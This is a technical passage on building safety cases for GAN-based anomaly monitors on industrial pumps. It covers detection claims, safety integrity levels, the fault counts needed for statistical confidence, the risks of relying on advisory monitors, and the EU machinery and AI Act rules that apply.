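Alarm records from other sites can support a safety case only if the supplier first states what the monitor should do. The basic claim is "this monitor detects fault F in time with probability p". For the pump, the supplier might claim that the monitor flags at least 90% of worn bearings at least 48 hours before they seize, at speeds from 1,500 to 2,000 revolutions per minute, with no more than one false alarm per pump a year.

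| Part of the claim | What the supplier has to settle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Which damage counts, and from what severity | Inspection reports on the bearings that technicians removed |
| Detection probability | The share of these faults that the monitor flags | Independent faults, including those it missed |
| Warning time | Whether the first flag leaves enough time to respond | Times of the first flag and of the failure |
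| False alarms | The number per pump and year | Healthy running at the final threshold |
| Unfamiliar data | What happens at speeds and loads absent from training | Tests outside the training range, and a fallback |
| Changes | Who may retrain the model, and which tests follow | Version records and repeated tests |

A weakness in one part weakens the whole claim. If the monitor flags 95% of worn bearings but only 90% of those flags come early enough, it gives a timely warning in 85.5% of cases, short of the claimed 90%. If the pump also spends a tenth of its time at speeds the model was not trained on, and the monitor gives no protection there, the figure drops to about 77%.

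Short warning times matter most for alarms and shutdowns. If an alarm rule waits for five flagged minutes, the operator takes ten minutes to respond and the shutdown takes two, the total is 17 minutes. A bearing that seizes 15 minutes after its first sign of trouble therefore has to count as a miss in the safety case, even though the flag would count as correct in a benchmark.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

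Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly when needed, such as by stopping a pump. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic systems is IEC 61508. Engineers first analyse the hazards, then define the safety function, then set a limit on how often it may fail, so the limit is based on the hazard rather than the detector's performance. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the same order in the standard's forerunner.

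Targets fall into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. HSE separates functions by how often they have to act. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that act more often or continuously. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists the bands for each level.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
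|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a pump's bearing would seize dangerously once every ten years if no shutdown stopped the pump first, and the owner will accept one such seizure every 2,000 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 200, or 0.5%, which is in the SIL 2 band.

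A conventional trip, which stops the pump when the bearing passes 90 °C, could meet that target. For a simple device, the average probability of failure on demand is λ·T/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year, this probability is 0.44%.

The formula covers equipment that breaks, but not equipment that works and still misjudges the data. For the temperature trip, engineers deal with that possibility through physical reasoning, asking whether a failing bearing always passes 90 °C early enough. For a GAN, misjudgement is likely to be the largest source of failure. A GAN that misses 5% of worn bearings, running on hardware as reliable as the trip's, would fail on about 5.4% of demands. That is 11 times the target, and better hardware would hardly reduce it.

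### Requirements that exist only in the data

A GAN that misses a pattern of wear will miss it again whenever it gets the same readings. Engineers call this a systematic failure, as opposed to the random failure of a relay. Functional-safety standards deal with systematic failures mainly by controlling how people specify, build and test a system.

That works well for the trip, whose requirement might be "stop the pump if the bearing stays above 90 °C for five seconds". A reviewer can find the line of code that does this and test it at 89 °C and 91 °C.

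A GAN contains no explicit rule for a worn bearing. Its specification is, in effect, the record of healthy running it learned from, plus a threshold. If that record lacks start-ups or includes three weeks of unnoticed wear, the specification is wrong, and the program can run as designed and still fail. The reviewer therefore has to check the data as they would a written requirement, including which pumps and seasons the data cover and whether anyone inspected the bearings at the time.

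More testing cannot replace that review. A one-minute window of readings taken once a second from three sensors holds 180 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁵⁴ possible windows, far too many to test.

Standards bodies have begun to address this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI:

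- AI inside a safety function, such as a GAN that stops the pump.
- A conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control.
- AI as a tool for developing a safety function, such as a GAN that makes test signals for a new trip.

Nemko Digital explains that TR 5469, as a technical report, offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. The requirements are to come in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which has one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

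DIN, the German standards body, says the first part is meant to be used with existing functional-safety standards, so a plant that follows it would still have to meet a failure target like the 0.5% above.

### How many faults a test needs

If a monitor misses a share m of all faults, and the faults in a test are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

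m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. The exact formula gives the 29 and 299 faults in the first section, and the number of faults needed rises quickly if the monitor misses any during the test.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% (the limit for SIL 1) | 29 | 46 | 61 |
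| Misses fewer than 1% (the limit for SIL 2) | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The test would need 2,995 faults with no misses for SIL 3 and almost 30,000 for SIL 4. The owner's target of 0.5% would need 598 faults with no misses, even if the hardware never fails.

A good monitor can also fail such a test by chance. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the SIL 2 limit, it would miss at least one of the 299 faults, and so fail, 78% of the time. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, it would still fail one test in four.

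If a company has 200 pumps and each wears out a bearing every ten years, it gets 20 cases a year and needs 15 years to collect 299. Retraining makes this worse, because each new version of the model is strictly a new detector. If a version is used for three months, five faults would occur in that time, and catching all five rules out only miss rates above 45%. The engineer can test each new version on recordings of all the earlier faults, but this is a sensible check only if nobody used those recordings to train the model or set its threshold.

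Repeated recordings do not solve the problem. If an engineer records each of 30 worn bearings ten times, the test has 300 recordings, but the results on one bearing will mostly agree. For k recordings of each of b bearings, the effective number of cases is roughly

n_eff = b·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same bearing. With ρ at 0.9, the 300 recordings are worth 33 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 9%, not 1%.

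Synthetic faults don't add to the count, for the reasons given earlier, but they can expose a weakness if the monitor misses a realistic one. Deliberately damaging 30 separate bearings gives 30 cases, but they support a claim only about that kind of damage, not about natural wear.

Nobody tests a temperature trip on 300 seizing bearings either. Its failure rate can come from experience with many identical devices, and its 90 °C limit has a physical explanation. A supplier could likewise combine earlier evidence about a GAN with new test results in a Bayesian calculation. If the earlier evidence were worth 200 detected faults, about 100 new ones would be enough for the 1% claim. But the supplier would have to justify the 200, and no physical law sets a GAN's boundary between healthy and faulty.

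### A GAN alone or beside a conventional trip

The pump's owner could rely on the GAN alone to stop the pump, or could keep the temperature trip and have the GAN advise the maintenance department. The table is based on the figures above and, for the advisory GAN, on the assumption that it flags 80% of worn bearings and staff act on 90% of those flags in time.

| | GAN as the only protection | Trip, with a GAN advising |
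|---|---|---|
| Failure on demand | 5.4% | 0.44% for the trip |
| Dangerous seizures, per pump | One in about 180 years | One in about 2,300 years if the GAN never helps, 8,000 if it does |
| Target of one in 2,000 years | Missed | Met without the GAN |
| Effect of a false flag | The pump stops | A technician inspects a healthy bearing |
| Faults to collect before relying on it | At least 598 | None for the safety target |

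The 8,000-year figure holds only if the trip and the GAN fail independently. If both read the same temperature sensor, a stuck sensor disables the trip and may mislead the GAN at the same time.

False stops are also a problem for the first design. At a false alarm rate of 0.005%, which operators could tolerate for alarms on a console, a pump scored every minute would stop for no reason about 26 times a year. A supplier can at least test for false stops quickly. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in ten years per pump, the supplier needs 30 pump-years without a false stop, which 200 pumps provide in under two months. Such a test covers only one season, but it is far easier than waiting 15 years for bearings to wear out.

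A better argument for giving a GAN a protective role is that it may detect faults that a trip cannot. For example, a loose impeller might show up only as vibration that is wrong for the pump's speed. Where no conventional protection exists, a GAN is probably better than nothing. The safety case should still treat the hazard as unprotected until there is evidence that the GAN detects that fault, and the owner should first consider inspections or a guard around the pump.

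The owner can also turn an advisory monitor into a protective system without changing the software. Suppose the owner relies on the figure of 8,000 years and tests the trip every three years instead of every year. The trip's probability of failure rises to 1.3%, and the trip alone would now allow a seizure about every 760 years. With the GAN, the interval is 2,700 years, so the plant still meets its target only because of the GAN. The GAN is now part of the safety function and needs the evidence required for that role.

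### Whether an advisory monitor can only add safety

Defenders of advisory monitors argue that these monitors cannot do harm, which is true as long as people behave as they did before. The trips and limits stay in place, and any fault the GAN catches is a bonus.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI can overlook safety-related information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. Their guidance does not include measurements of how often this happens, so each plant has to estimate the size of the effect from its own records.

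A simple calculation shows how much reliance a plant can afford. If the monitor catches a share r of faults and inspections independently catch a share i, together they catch

1 − (1 − r)(1 − i)

If the monitor catches 50% of faults (r) and inspections catch 60% (i), the plant catches 80% with both. If the technicians then stop inspecting, it catches only 50%, fewer than before it bought the monitor. To catch as many faults as before, the plant needs inspections to still catch 20%. A plant whose inspections already catch 90% can tolerate a much smaller drop, to 80%.

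The overall detection rate can also rise while the rate for one type of fault falls. For example, the monitor may catch most worn bearings but no cracked impellers. If inspections become less thorough and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the plant may still find more faults overall than before, but it will find only half as many cracked impellers.

The reason for buying a monitor often creates pressure to cut inspections. The joint guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI maintenance for a generator, with targets of 15% lower maintenance costs and 25% less downtime. The only risk listed in the assessment is that the plant may replace equipment too early. It omits the error that matters for safety, which is the AI giving no warning before the generator fails.

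Plants can limit the danger by keeping their inspection schedule until they have data on missed faults. Technicians who inspect without seeing the anomaly score are less likely to skip a machine that looks healthy on the screen, and their reports show which faults the monitor missed. The same guidance recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

### What the law requires

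The European Union has the most detailed rules, and they changed in 2026. Its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety component as a physical or digital part, including software, that a supplier sells separately to perform a safety function and whose failure would endanger people. The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

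According to the European Parliament's summary, an independent body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation does not define that phrase. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that it might cover only models that keep learning after installation, or also models that are trained once and then frozen. On the first reading, a detector that adapts to each new window would need the assessment, but a frozen MAD-GAN would not. A supplier planning to let a GAN stop machines should settle this early with an assessment body.

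Retraining could also count as a "substantial modification", which can bring new duties. The regulation limits the term to changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a hazard or increase a risk, and that call for new protective measures. A manufacturer that plans its retraining in advance, with limits and tests, is therefore less likely to face these duties than one that retrains in response to nuisance alarms.

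The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation, including a new definition of "safety component", enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as critical infrastructure |
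| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the deadline for matching rules on machinery |

Most of the AI Act's duties will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by the last date in the table. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that this regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

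Under the amended AI Act, a component is a safety component if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that a plant uses solely for purposes such as performance or convenience is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Calling a monitor "advisory" does not settle whether it has a safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list detecting abnormal behaviour and detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone as examples of safety functions. They count missed detections, false alarms, delays and drift as possible failures. They also require the danger to be more than theoretical, so a monitor that works beside an independent trip is less likely to count. The draft predates the amended law and is not binding.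 The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

If the pump supplies a town with water, the earlier date may apply. The European Commission lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity among high-risk uses. A system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. If a public authority is to use the system, however, it must comply by August 2030. The amending regulation does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change.

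The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations where complying with it might undermine nuclear safety. In Britain, where these EU rules do not govern the workplace, HSE treats everything a safety function needs, including utilities, as part of the safety-related system. For a GAN that stops a pump, that system would include the sensors, the network, the server and its power supply.

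The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it is the most specific to industrial plants. It holds people responsible for functional safety and cautions that AI systems may not meet the safety standards such plants require. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set performance limits below which the plant returns to its non-AI systems.

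### What a certificate would cover

A supplier may offer a certificate in place of the evidence above, so the buyer has to check its scope. A certificate that a controller is suitable for SIL 2 covers the controller's hardware and software. It does not show how many worn bearings a GAN will miss after training on a particular plant's data.

A certificate for the detector itself would have to specify the trained version, the faults, the operating range and the threshold, and the buyer would need a new assessment after any change beyond those limits. Among the GANs described earlier, the vial inspection system comes closest to this, because its client fixed a test kit and a pass mark. The equivalent for the pump would be a set of worn bearings that the supplier has never seen, taken from many different machines, and a pass mark that the owner sets before the test.
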